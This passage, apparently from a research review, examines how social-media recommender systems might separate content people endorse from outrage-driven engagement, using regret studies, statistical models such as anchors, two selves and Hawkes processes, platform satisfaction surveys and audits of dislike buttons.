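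That result is weaker than it sounds, because participants reported both the gap and the regret in the same survey after the session. A person who feels bad about the last ten minutes may well decide they had meant to stay for only two. The researchers would have had to ask people about their plans before they opened the app to rule this out.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to forecast regret before a session began. The reported gap did not exist yet, so the forecast relied on clues such as the time of day and how much the person had used the phone the day before. Given one session that a participant regretted more than usual and one that they didn't, the model correctly picked the first about 73% of the time. Adding smartwatch data raised this to 74%. The forecasts met the team's standard for practical use in only five of the 19 people with usable watch data.

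Ahmed and colleagues review earlier studies with similar findings. Lukoff and colleagues examined 86,402 sessions and found that people's reasons for opening an app predicted how meaningful the session felt, but the session's length did not. Guo and colleagues used a language model to analyse more than 34,000 screenshots and found that people drifted from their original purpose in about 60% of sessions, and that regret was highest in those sessions.

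This evidence is about overuse. It could also be evidence about outrage if quarrels keep people from leaving, but Ahmed and colleagues recorded only which app was open, not what was on the screen. Their figures for individual apps don't suggest that outrage plays a special role. Average regret was highest for YouTube (3.80) and TikTok (3.61), while X, which has a reputation for arguments, had one of the lowest averages (2.53). Few of the sessions were on X, so this comparison is weak.

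Participants also regretted sessions more between midnight and ten in the morning, even after the researchers controlled for those sessions being longer. If Dana was up past midnight, some of her regret at breakfast may have been about losing sleep. She might have felt much the same after an hour of holiday photographs at that time, so her regret alone is not enough to determine whether a feed should show her fewer insults or stop keeping her up late.

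Another study in the same review, by Cho and colleagues, found that people often regret scrolling through a feed but rarely regret active uses such as posting and sending messages. Taken at face value, this would mean Dana was less likely to regret her reply than to regret scrolling. But active use includes both a furious reply to a stranger and a birthday message to a friend, so the category isn't much use for judging how regrettable either one is.

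### How far to trust what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers. Milli and colleagues mention two reasons, which are that what people say often fails to predict what they do, and that study participants may pick up hints about which answer the researchers would like. A third is that people give up almost nothing to answer a question, while an hour spent quarrelling online could have gone to something else. If a man tells a survey that he hates political arguments but joins one every night, an economist may reasonably doubt his answer.

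The suspicion that people give answers that make them look good is strongest for questions about news. Almost nobody likes to admit wanting unreliable news, and the coins in Kim and colleagues' study were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by spending them on reliable news. The suspicion is weaker for the Twitter study, because people trying to look fair-minded would be unlikely to keep many attacks on their opponents and throw out the opponents' own tweets, as participants did.

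The Twitter study also limits the effect of people saying yes too readily, because each person answered the same question about both timelines, with the tweets mixed together. That bias will largely cancel out when the timelines are compared. A bias specific to angry tweets would remain, and the survey may have introduced one by asking people how angry a tweet made them. If that question came first, it could have put them off tweets they would otherwise have accepted.

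Mood could also lead people to reject things they value. Someone who has just read a report on a hospital that hid patients' deaths might be too upset to want "tweets like" it, but be glad a week later to have seen it. The phrase "tweets like" is also ambiguous, because one tweet can resemble another in author, subject or tone.

A large survey at Meta shows that users' stated preferences depend on how the question is worded. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions that users in 18 countries answered after a video, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 responses to each. The questions asked whether the video was worth the person's time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time well spent and 0.58 with answers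 about interests. Both correlations are substantial, but each leaves more than half of the variation in one answer unexplained by the other.

The same survey partly counters the complaint that answers don't predict behaviour. Bakhshi and colleagues built a model that used people's past activity to predict whether they would come back the next day. It was right 78% of the time, and adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. Neither of the other answers made a reliable difference.

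This success does little to separate wanting from endorsing, because the question that best predicted behaviour was itself about behaviour. A hate-reader or the journalist could truthfully answer that they are very likely to return for more posts like this one. The question about time well spent did not improve the forecast, yet it comes closer to what Dana could have told the platform at breakfast.

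That suggests a more basic reply to the economists: people's answers shouldn't be judged by how well they predict behaviour. If the two always matched, there would be no point in asking. Regret is informative exactly when someone did one thing and wishes they had done another.

Behaviour also depends on circumstances, just as answers depend on wording. Ahmed and colleagues describe a field experiment in which 280 people used One Sec, an app that made them wait briefly when they tried to open a distracting app and offered them the chance not to open it. Over six weeks they opened those apps 57% less often. People who take part in such an experiment may already want to cut down, so the effect on everyone else could be smaller. But a short wait can hardly have changed how much the participants valued the apps. If opening the apps revealed what they preferred, so did later choosing not to, even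 though the two choices imply different preferences.

Choices are better evidence than survey answers when people give up something substantial to make them. Opening an insulting thread takes a second, hardly more than answering a survey question. A newspaper subscription costs money every month, and people's decisions to subscribe are closer to what they say in surveys. In Yan and Miller's study of newspaper readers, polarizing articles kept people on the site but did not sell subscriptions.

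## Statistical models that separate wanting from endorsing

Clicks alone aren't enough to separate a post's value from its power to provoke, so several research teams have estimated value by combining actions that platforms already log with an assumption about how people behave.

### Anchoring value to a single button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, built their model around the "See less often" button, which users could press when Twitter recommended a tweet in a notification. They assumed that nobody presses this button on a tweet they value. The button therefore serves as an anchor, an action whose relation to latent value the model takes as known. The model then interprets every other action by how often it occurs together with the anchor.

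In the model, a tweet either has value for the user or has none. The simplest version assumes that people press the button only on tweets they don't value, and that their chance of pressing it on such a tweet is the same whatever else they do with the tweet. It follows that

P(button | reply) = P(no value | reply) × P(button | no value)

because a press after a reply can happen only if the tweet had no value and the user then chose to press. Dividing both sides by the last term gives a formula that works for any action:

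P(no value | action) = P(button | action) ÷ P(button | no value)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people press the button on 1% of the tweets they don't value, and that they press it after 0.4% of their replies and 0.02% of their likes. By the formula, 40% of replies (0.4 ÷ 1) and 2% of likes (0.02 ÷ 1) went to tweets they didn't value. For example, 100,000 replies would produce 400 presses. Since people press the button on only one in 100 tweets they don't value, 400 presses imply that 40,000 of the replies went to such tweets.

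The log contains the 0.4% and the 0.02% but not the 1%, since it doesn't show which tweets people didn't value. The researchers therefore assumed that half of all notifications had value. If people press the button on 0.5% of all notifications, and only on the half without value, the rate for that half is 1%. If 80% of notifications had no value instead, the rate would be 0.625%, and the formula would give 64% for replies and 3.2% for likes. Replies are twenty times as likely as likes to lack value in both cases, so the assumption changes the percentages but not how the actions rank.

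### What happened on Twitter

When Milli, Belli and Hardt tried the simple version on three days of notifications to millions of users, almost every result was impossible because it exceeded 100%. People tend to open a tweet before they decide that they want fewer like it, so presses are common after clicks for reasons that have little to do with value. If people pressed the button after 3% of clicks, for example, the formula would put the share of clicks on tweets with no value at 300%.

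Their full model lets the chance of a button press depend on whether the user opened the tweet, so it compares opened tweets only with other opened tweets. If people press the button on 9% of the tweets they open but don't value, and on 3% of all the tweets they open, then a third of their clicks went to tweets they didn't value.

To estimate how often people open tweets they don't value, the team compared notifications Twitter sent at random with notifications its algorithm chose. They assumed that people valued none of the random tweets and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people opened 2% of the random notifications and 6% of the chosen ones. They would then open 2% of the tweets they don't value and 10% of the tweets they do, because the average of 2% and 10% is 6%.

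Outrage can distort this step, because an algorithm that picks provocative tweets will also raise the opening rate, and the method will attribute the increase to value. The researchers give a similar warning about algorithms trained to maximise clicks.

The full model estimated that people valued about 65% of the tweets they clicked on, 93% of those they replied to, and an even higher share of those they retweeted. The 93% looks high beside Donati and Song's Facebook advertisements, where most comments were critical. Friendly replies may well have been more common on Twitter because its notifications were often about accounts people probably knew, while the advertisements reached strangers.

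The researchers did not compare the estimates with users' own answers, though they recommend doing so. They checked whether the results looked reasonable. One criterion was that every action except turning off notifications should make value more likely. A finding that most replies were hostile would have counted against the model, so this check could not have revealed a problem with angry replies.

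### When hate-readers leave the button alone

The method fails if people who reply in anger press the button at a different rate from other people who don't value a tweet. Suppose 40% of replies go to tweets without value, but the repliers are hate-readers who mean to keep reading, so they press the button on 0.1% of such tweets instead of 1%. Then 100,000 replies produce only 40 presses, and the formula gives 4%, a tenth of the true figure. If angry repliers instead pressed more often than others, at 2%, the formula would give 80%. It's impossible to tell from the log alone which is happening.

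A hate-reader who doesn't click "See less often" arguably does value the tweets in some sense. The choice of anchor largely determines what "value" means in this model. With "See less often" as the anchor, it means roughly that the user would not ask for fewer such tweets, which is closer to wanting than to endorsing. The like button would not be a safer anchor because, as Milli, Belli and Hardt point out, people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

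### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and whether to leave when the last item didn't appeal to the impulsive self. They define the user's welfare as the reflective self's welfare.

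The model has four quantities. The average value of an item to the reflective self is v, and the value of spending the same time elsewhere is W. The probability that the reflective self would like another item after each one is q. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive self is p, which the researchers call moreishness.

On average, the reflective self gets something out of the first 1/(1 − q) items. After that, the visit continues only as long as each item hooks the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These extra items give the reflective self nothing, and each costs it W. So the averages for a visit are:

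items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The reflective self wants five items and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its items more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Chance that an item hooks the user | Items viewed per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
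| 80% | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 92% | 0 | 0 |

At 92%, a visit would leave the user worse off than staying away, so the user stops opening the app. A platform that measured only visit length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest visits gives the user no benefit.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If no item hooks the user but q rises to about 0.89, visits again last nine items, and welfare is 18 instead of 6. The platform cannot use visit length to distinguish these two cases.

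The same formulas can describe a feed with insults added. Suppose ordinary posts hook the user half the time, as in the second row of the table. The platform replaces a fifth of them with insults that have no value and hook the user 90% of the time, while q stays the same. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a mixed feed behaves like the weighted average of its parts, so p becomes 0.58 and v becomes 2.4. Visits grow from 6 items to about 6.4, but welfare falls from 9 to about 5.6.

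### Telling the two selves apart

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra data that could separate the two selves. A platform could ask people how much they had meant to view. If they wanted five items and viewed nine, setting the four extra items equal to p/(1 − p) gives p = 0.8. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, the gap between intended and actual viewing predicted regret better than total time did, which gives some reason to think the gap matters.

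A platform could also insert a reminder to take a break, since people who are only hooked will tend to leave while those who still want more will mostly carry on. Or it could count visitors as well as minutes, because longer visits by fewer people suggest that the feed is hooking those who remain. These ideas come from a theoretical model that the researchers did not test on data.

The model describes Dana's evening fairly well, since she probably had good reasons to open the app and then stayed too long. But it counts the unwanted items at the end of a visit only as wasted time, so in the model an insult that keeps her awake is no worse than a dull video.

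The model describes habitual hate-readers badly. It assumes that the reflective self decides whether to visit and knows roughly what a visit will be like. This implies that someone who opens a detested columnist's page every Thursday is better off for it.

### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, divide the appeal of each item instead of dividing the user. Enrichment is what a person gets from an item, and temptation is its immediate pull. Both can differ from one person to the next. The method compares what people choose with how they rate it afterwards:

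choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = r × enrichment + (1 − r) × temptation

The identifying assumption is that r is greater than c, meaning that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. This is plausible for films, because rating usually involves more reflection than choosing.

Let c be 0.25 and r be 0.75, which are typical values in the team's simulations. Suppose a viewer's behaviour gives a quarrelsome talk show a choice score of 8 and a rating score of 4. With these weights, enrichment plus temptation equals the sum of the two scores, which is 12. The rating score minus the choice score is −4, which is half of enrichment minus temptation, so enrichment is 8 less than temptation. The show therefore has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10. By the same calculation, a documentary with a choice score of 5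 and a rating score of 7 has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 4.

The answer depends on the weights. If ratings reflected enrichment alone, the talk show's enrichment would be 4 instead of 2. Since a platform doesn't know the weights, the algorithm estimates them together with every item's scores, adjusting both until the predicted choices and ratings match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

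The most enriching item is not always the best one to recommend, because the user may not choose it. One member of the team rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. The method therefore ranks items by the enrichment that the user can expect after allowing for the alternatives:

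expected enrichment = P(chosen) × item's enrichment + P(not chosen) × enrichment of the alternative

Suppose that what the viewer would do instead of watching is worth 3. The documentary is worth 8, but the viewer will choose it only 20% of the time, so recommending it yields 4.0 on average. A lighter science programme worth 6, with a 70% chance of being chosen, yields 5.1 and is the better recommendation. At midnight, when the alternative is sleep and is worth 9, recommending nothing is best because it yields 9, compared with 8.8 for the documentary and 6.9 for the science programme. To make this calculation, a platform would need to know roughly what its users do when they are not using it, and the team suggests asking them in short surveys.

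### Tests on films and simulated viewers

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items. Their method gave users more enrichment than recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so this test could not show whether real people do.

A second test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people skipped, so the team reconstructed plausible choices from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone. They then fitted the model to this data and used it to simulate viewers, and their method performed best again. The films and ratings were real, but the viewers who benefited were simulated according to the model's own rules.

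Anwar and colleagues say that their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook, because people on a social feed take in a post almost as soon as it appears. Someone can therefore read an insult before deciding whether to read it.

Even on a video site, a rating may record approval of a programme instead of endorsement of the choice to watch it. The journalist who monitors a hostile outlet might watch its programme every day and give it one star. The model would treat her frequent choices and low ratings as a sign of temptation and steer her away from something she needs. It could make the same mistake with a viewer who calmly chose a documentary about a hospital scandal and rated it while furious at the hospital. That viewer's choice was more reflective than the rating, but the model assumes the reverse.

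### Judging a visit by when people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer value from the timing of later visits. Their identifying assumption is that an impulsive pull fades quickly, while the effect of something worthwhile lasts longer. They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. In their version, a visit made t days ago adds this much to the rate at which a person opens the app today:

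a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The first term is the impulsive pull and the second is the lasting effect. On average, the impulsive pull leads directly to a₁ extra visits and the lasting effect to a₂, and the learner estimates how both numbers depend on what the person saw. The impulsive pull fades at speed β₁, which is faster than β₂, the speed at which the lasting effect fades. The full rate adds these contributions from all past visits to a constant base rate.

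Suppose β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in most of the team's simulations. An evening of insults has an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, and an evening of news from friends has an a₁ of 0.1 and an a₂ of 0.4. Each evening leads directly to half an extra visit on average, but the timing differs.

| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day after insults | Extra visits per day after friends' news |
|---|---|---|
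| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

At first the insults pull the user back about twice as strongly as the friends' news, but a day later the news has the larger effect. Fitting the model means finding the values of a₁, a₂ and the other quantities that make the recorded visits most likely. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data this procedure finds the true values, if the two effects fade at different speeds and the items the user sees are varied enough.

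The proof also requires that what a user sees does not depend on the timing of their earlier visits. A feed that learns from each visit, as Dana's does, violates this condition.

The method also needs a lot of data. Agarwal and colleagues tested it only on simulated users, one at a time, with up to about a million visits each. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take more than 250 years to make that many visits. They suggest pooling the records of similar people, which would help if those people like and regret the same things.

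A quick fade can also follow useful items. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models useful items as making people use a platform more often, but assumes that interest declines with extended use. Someone who has watched six good cookery videos may stay away for a few days because they have had enough. An algorithm that only separates fast-fading effects from lasting ones could then wrongly estimate that the videos had a weak lasting effect.

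### Whether a hate-reader's returns defeat the model

Dana checked the thread twice that evening, and if she had forgotten it by the weekend, the model would correctly attribute her visits to impulse. But if a hate-reader has returned to the same columnist for years, and their visits depend on finding the columnist there, the effect lasts for weeks and the model counts it as value. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which people may keep returning regardless of their experience.

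The base rate is a partial safeguard. If the reader opens the site every Thursday regardless of what it showed the week before, the model can attribute those visits to the base rate and credit none of them to the columnist. Some of the credit may be deserved, since the journalist endorses her regular returns to the hostile outlet. The model cannot distinguish her from a reader who would like to stop.

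In an experiment that hid toxic posts from people's feeds for six weeks, those people opened Twitter less often. The result is inconclusive because insults may have a lasting pull, which would undermine the model, or a brief one that new insults renew every day, which would fit it. A platform could find out which by hiding insults from some users and recording whether their visits fell within a day or two or declined over several weeks.

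### Learning what each signal means for each user

Dana replies mostly when she is annoyed, while her brother may reply to every friend who posts a photograph. Interaction-grounded learning tries to infer what a signal such as a reply means for each person. Researchers first developed it with brain-computer interfaces in mind, and *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to recommendations.

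The method assumes that a user is satisfied with, dissatisfied with or indifferent to each item, and that indifference is the most common. It also assumes that each user expresses a given attitude the same way for every item, and that each of their signals corresponds to only one attitude.

The learner first looks for signals that reveal a strong attitude of either kind, by predicting from a user's reaction which item they saw. Suppose the platform shows Dana ten posts equally often, so a random guess is right 10% of the time. Silence barely improves the guess, because it could follow almost any of them. But if half of her replies go to the post about lazy nurses, a reply raises the chance that she saw that post to 50%.

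If a user is indifferent to more than half of what they see, a reaction that more than doubles an item's probability shows that they were not indifferent to that item. For example, if Dana is such a user, learning that she was indifferent this time can at most double the probability of any particular post.

This step cannot distinguish delight from fury. An earlier version of the method had only two states and treated every strong reaction as satisfaction. In data from an image service with hundreds of millions of users, that version produced about 34% more dislikes than the service's existing system, which used a formula engineers had designed by hand. The three-state version learns to tell delight from fury by using a signal that is certainly negative, such as a dislike. It produced about as many dislikes as the existing system and about 30% fewer than a system optimized only for clicks.

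Many dissatisfied people never press "dislike", so the designer estimates the share who do, and the learner weights each dislike more heavily to compensate. If the estimate is one in five, a dislike counts as −5 and any other strong reaction as +1. Five strong reactions from dissatisfied people, one of them a dislike, add up to −1, so the learner correctly avoids the item.

Hate-readers can defeat this correction the same way they defeat the anchor. If only one in ten of their hostile reactions is a dislike, ten reactions add up to 9 − 5 = +4, and the learner selects more of what they hate. With these weights, the total is positive whenever fewer than one in six hostile reactions is a dislike.

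In an earlier simulation by Maghakian and colleagues, dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" 20% of the time and otherwise skipped the item, and the algorithm still learned to treat skips as a sign of dissatisfaction. It took longer when dislikes were rarer. Each signal in that simulation came from only one attitude, however, whereas Dana uses the same reply button to congratulate her brother and rebuke strangers. A platform could read the replies and treat friendly and hostile ones as separate signals.

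### A simulation with the angry face

Maghakian and colleagues also ran a simulation based on 2016 Facebook posts by ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times*. They used the angry face as the certainly negative signal and compared their three-state method with ranking by emoji reactions and ranking by comments. Ranking by comments made simulated readers of three of the five outlets more dissatisfied than ranking by emoji reactions did. The three-state method did well for readers of all five.

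The researchers had no record of how real readers felt, so they classified each reader group's experience of a post as positive, neutral or negative based partly on the post's reaction counts. Even an angry face may not indicate a negative experience, since readers who value the hospital report may press it too.

Later work on interaction-grounded learning has mostly strengthened the mathematics. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gives the first guarantee for the personalised form, that the learner's average result approaches that of the best rule available to it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to cases where one recommendation affects what happens next, which is closer to a real feed. The paper also describes work from 2025 on learning from feedback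 in ordinary language. That work might one day help with replies, but its guarantees depend on a reliable way to verify the signals.

### What each method needs and how researchers tested it

| Method | What it needs | What researchers tested it on | Tested on hostile engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor (Milli, Belli and Hardt) | A button that people press only on items they don't value, at a rate that other actions don't affect once the model allows for opening the item | Three days of Twitter notifications, with no survey check | No; friendly and angry replies counted alike |
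| Two selves (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Data beyond visit length, such as surveys, responses to breaks or visitor numbers | Mathematical examples only | No |
| Enrichment and temptation (Anwar and colleagues) | Choices, ratings that are more reflective than choices, and some knowledge of what users do elsewhere | Simulated users, and real film ratings with simulated choices | No |
| Return times (Agarwal and colleagues) | Long records of visits, and impulses that fade faster than value | Simulated users | No |
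| Interaction-grounded learning (Maghakian and colleagues) | One certainly negative signal, and users who express each attitude consistently | An image service, and simulations that include Facebook news | Only in simulation, with the angry face taken as dissatisfaction |

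## Dislike buttons and satisfaction surveys

A platform could ask Dana whether she values posts like the one about lazy nurses. It can put a "dislike" or "not interested" button next to every post, or show a short survey after a small random sample of posts. Anyone can press a button at any time, so the people who do may differ from those who don't. With a survey, the platform chooses whom to ask, but people still choose whether to answer.

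Few users answer satisfaction surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those surveys. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer at most once every seven weeks. Platforms can't rank posts by answers they almost never receive, so they train models to predict what each user would have said.

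### How a few answers reach everyone's feed

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does this. One of its surveys asks whether the user liked a recent video. Another asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, whether the trouble is that it is sexual, hateful, violent, uninteresting or something else. A model learns from the answers, together with data about the users and the videos, to estimate the chance that any user would give a particular answer about any video. These estimates then join the ranking score:

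score = w₁ × P(answer 1) + w₂ × P(answer 2) + … + scores for likes, follows and other actions

A weight can be negative, as one would expect for "I don't like it". Dana's feed originally scored the insult to nurses at 0.77 and her brother's holiday photograph at 0.36. Suppose the predicted chance that she would say she dislikes a post is 70% for the insult and 5% for the photograph. With a weight of −0.5, the insult falls to 0.42 and the photograph to about 0.34, so the insult still comes first. With a weight of −1, they score 0.07 and 0.31, and the photograph comes first. Even a perfect prediction of Dana's answer won't change the order if the platform gives it too little weight.

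Meta has tested a more cautious version. Bakhshi and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return for more posts like a given video. They raised a video's score only if the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 76%, and lowered it only if the chance was below 38%. They chose the lower threshold so that about 60% of demotions would be correct, which means about 40% would affect videos the user might well have come back for.

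Survey answers can also teach a system how to interpret engagement. YouTube explained in 2021 that if someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars, its recommendation system learns to give that person's shares little weight. In principle, it could also learn to give Dana's angry replies little weight.

Whether it does depends on the model. Bakhshi and colleagues' model is a weighted sum of inputs, including predicted engagement, and the weights are fixed. If people who comment on videos are usually pleased with them, a predicted comment will count as a good sign for everyone. The model would then get Dana's case wrong unless another input, such as the topic or her past use of negative buttons, offset the predicted comment.

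### Facebook's predicted dislikes

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gathers platforms' own findings from leaked and published documents and from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts. One reported that its predictions of people's answers typically correlated at about 0.2 with their real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions may improve a feed on average, but they are a poor guide to what Dana would say about a particular post.

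Dislikes are scarce too. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook found that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. The company nevertheless trained a model to predict dislikes from simple negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used the predictions in ranking. Compared with a control group, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and answers about whether posts led to useful political discussions improved by 4.3%. The prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

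This is some of the best public evidence that direct feedback can reduce rage bait. Dana would benefit even if she never pressed the X, as long as enough people like her did. But the figures don't show whether people saw fewer posts that deserved the anger they caused, such as the report on the hospital, as well as fewer insults.

### Newer tests of surveys

YouTube began using viewing time in its recommendations in 2012, after finding that people clicked on videos and then left. It later concluded that viewing time was not enough either, because people may regret staying up late to watch random videos. YouTube now asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. A model predicts the rating for everyone else. YouTube tests the model on survey answers withheld from training, but the company's account gives no accuracy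 figures.

vidIQ's *YouTube Algorithm Loves These Video Metrics* quotes a YouTube product manager who speaks of "millions of surveys per month". YouTube's system also learns from more than 80 billion other pieces of information a day, so survey answers are a tiny part of its data.

In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta reports asking randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules of thumb predicted a match, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. A small model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%. Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users.

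The table compares this test with three others on live platforms.

| Test | What the survey asked | Ratings and complaints | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels (Meta) | Does this video match your interests? | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Improved, but no figure given |
| Meta video feed (Bakhshi and colleagues), 14 days | How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.4% | Visits per user +0.03% |
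| TikTok (Yu and colleagues) | Did you like this video? Is it suitable for TikTok? | Dislikes −2.6%, reports −1.8% | Long-term retention +0.01%, from one improvement to the model |
| Kuaishou (Li and colleagues), 7 days, two settings | Are you satisfied with this video? | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% | A seven-day retention measure +0.04% in both |

(Bakhshi and colleagues describe their changes as percentage points, but visits per user are not a percentage, so the table treats the figures as relative changes.)

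The effects on return visits are tiny. An increase of 0.03% means three more visits for every 10,000, too few for a user to notice, though a company with a billion users would. Still, in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking helps retention, so these results are an advance. They also weaken the excuse that a company must lose users if it ranks by anything but engagement.

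It is less clear that the surveys separate wanting from endorsing. In Meta's Reels test, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and on Kuaishou people watched, commented and forwarded more. Perhaps the feeds simply got better. But asking people whether a post matches their interests does little to identify outrage clicks. Dana, a nurse, could truthfully give a post about nurses' pay the top rating for matching her interests while wishing she had never seen it.

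Kuaishou's way of checking its survey has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues showed that people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying and less than usual with videos they call unsatisfying, and took this as evidence that the answers are reliable. A company that checks its survey questions this way might discard the questions that best identify rage bait.

None of the four tests reports what happened to rage bait in particular.

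### What happens when people press the buttons

Companies' tests show what a button does for users in general. Outside researchers have run audits, mostly with software-controlled accounts, to find out what it does for the person who presses it.

The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for a healthier internet, ran an early large study of real users in 2022. It gave volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, and the group determined which of YouTube's own buttons each press secretly triggered. Later suggestions resembled the rejected videos least when the press triggered "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla also found that participants tried many tactics to control their recommendations and generally thought YouTube's controls were ineffective.

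Volunteers keep watching other videos between button presses, which makes the effect of the presses harder to isolate. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) therefore used 139 automated accounts in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, militant atheism, the American political left or the American political right. By then, the topic made up between 20% and 37% of the recommendations on the account's homepage. The account then repeated a single action 40 times.

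| Repeated action | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% |
| Delete a watched video from the history | −77% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Press "dislike" on a watched video | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% |
| Open a recommended video and press "dislike" | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

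The "Don't recommend channel" button almost eliminated recommendations from the rejected channels, but other channels on the same topic still filled between 16% and 24% of the homepage. With a similar button, Dana would stop seeing the stranger who insulted nurses but would still see others who post similar insults.

Opening a video to dislike it was the least effective use of a button, possibly because the click suggested interest. The share of right-wing videos rose from 26% to 34%, though with so few accounts that may be chance. No action reliably affected the recommendations YouTube shows beside a video while it plays.

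Liu and colleagues surveyed American YouTube users and estimated that 44% did not know about "Not interested", the most effective button. Although 94% knew about "dislike", only 38% of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations had used it to get rid of them.

TikTok's "Not Interested" button is powerful too, and hardly easier to find. Users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained accounts to like cooking videos, copied their viewing histories onto new accounts, and made the copies behave differently over the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested", which is about what an account with no history would see.

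The copies that pressed the button had first watched each cooking video, so on TikTok pressing it can outweigh the attention that came before. That is encouraging for anyone who can't help looking. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten of 15 runs but made no reliable difference in the other five.

The effect can also wear off. Some accounts went back to watching the topic after 200 videos of showing no interest. The topic returned in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped it, and less often for accounts that had pressed the button.

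Neither audit included accounts that argued in the comments. Dana might press "not interested" on one insult and reply to the next three, and it remains untested which would affect the feed more.

### X's "unregretted user-seconds"

In January 2025, Elon Musk wrote that X aimed to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". He complained that the site was promoting too much negativity, which increased the time people spent there but not the time they were glad to have spent. To pursue that goal, X would have to subtract the seconds people regret from the total.

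X measures viewing time in seconds, but it does not seem to have published a definition of regret, a survey question about it or any results. Its published formula rewards each second of viewing equally, whether or not the user later regrets it. The formula's closest measure of regret is its penalties for buttons such as "not interested". Dana pressed none of them, so the formula registered no regret for her whole evening. X may survey its users privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether regret has risen or fallen.

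YouTube's valued watchtime is a way of measuring much the same thing. Its weakness is that viewers rate a video soon after watching it, and Dana didn't feel regret until breakfast. Cunningham and colleagues mention a survey that would suit her better, in which a platform asks people at the start of a visit about their previous one.

Such a survey would be hard to use for ranking, because when someone rates a whole evening badly, the platform can't tell whether the insults or the late hour spoiled it. Platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that most changes to ranking move people's overall satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect. The survey would miss anyone who regrets using X so much that they never return.

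### Who answers, and to which question

People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them. To correct for this, TikTok uses a second model to predict how likely each user is to respond, and gives more weight to answers from people who rarely do.

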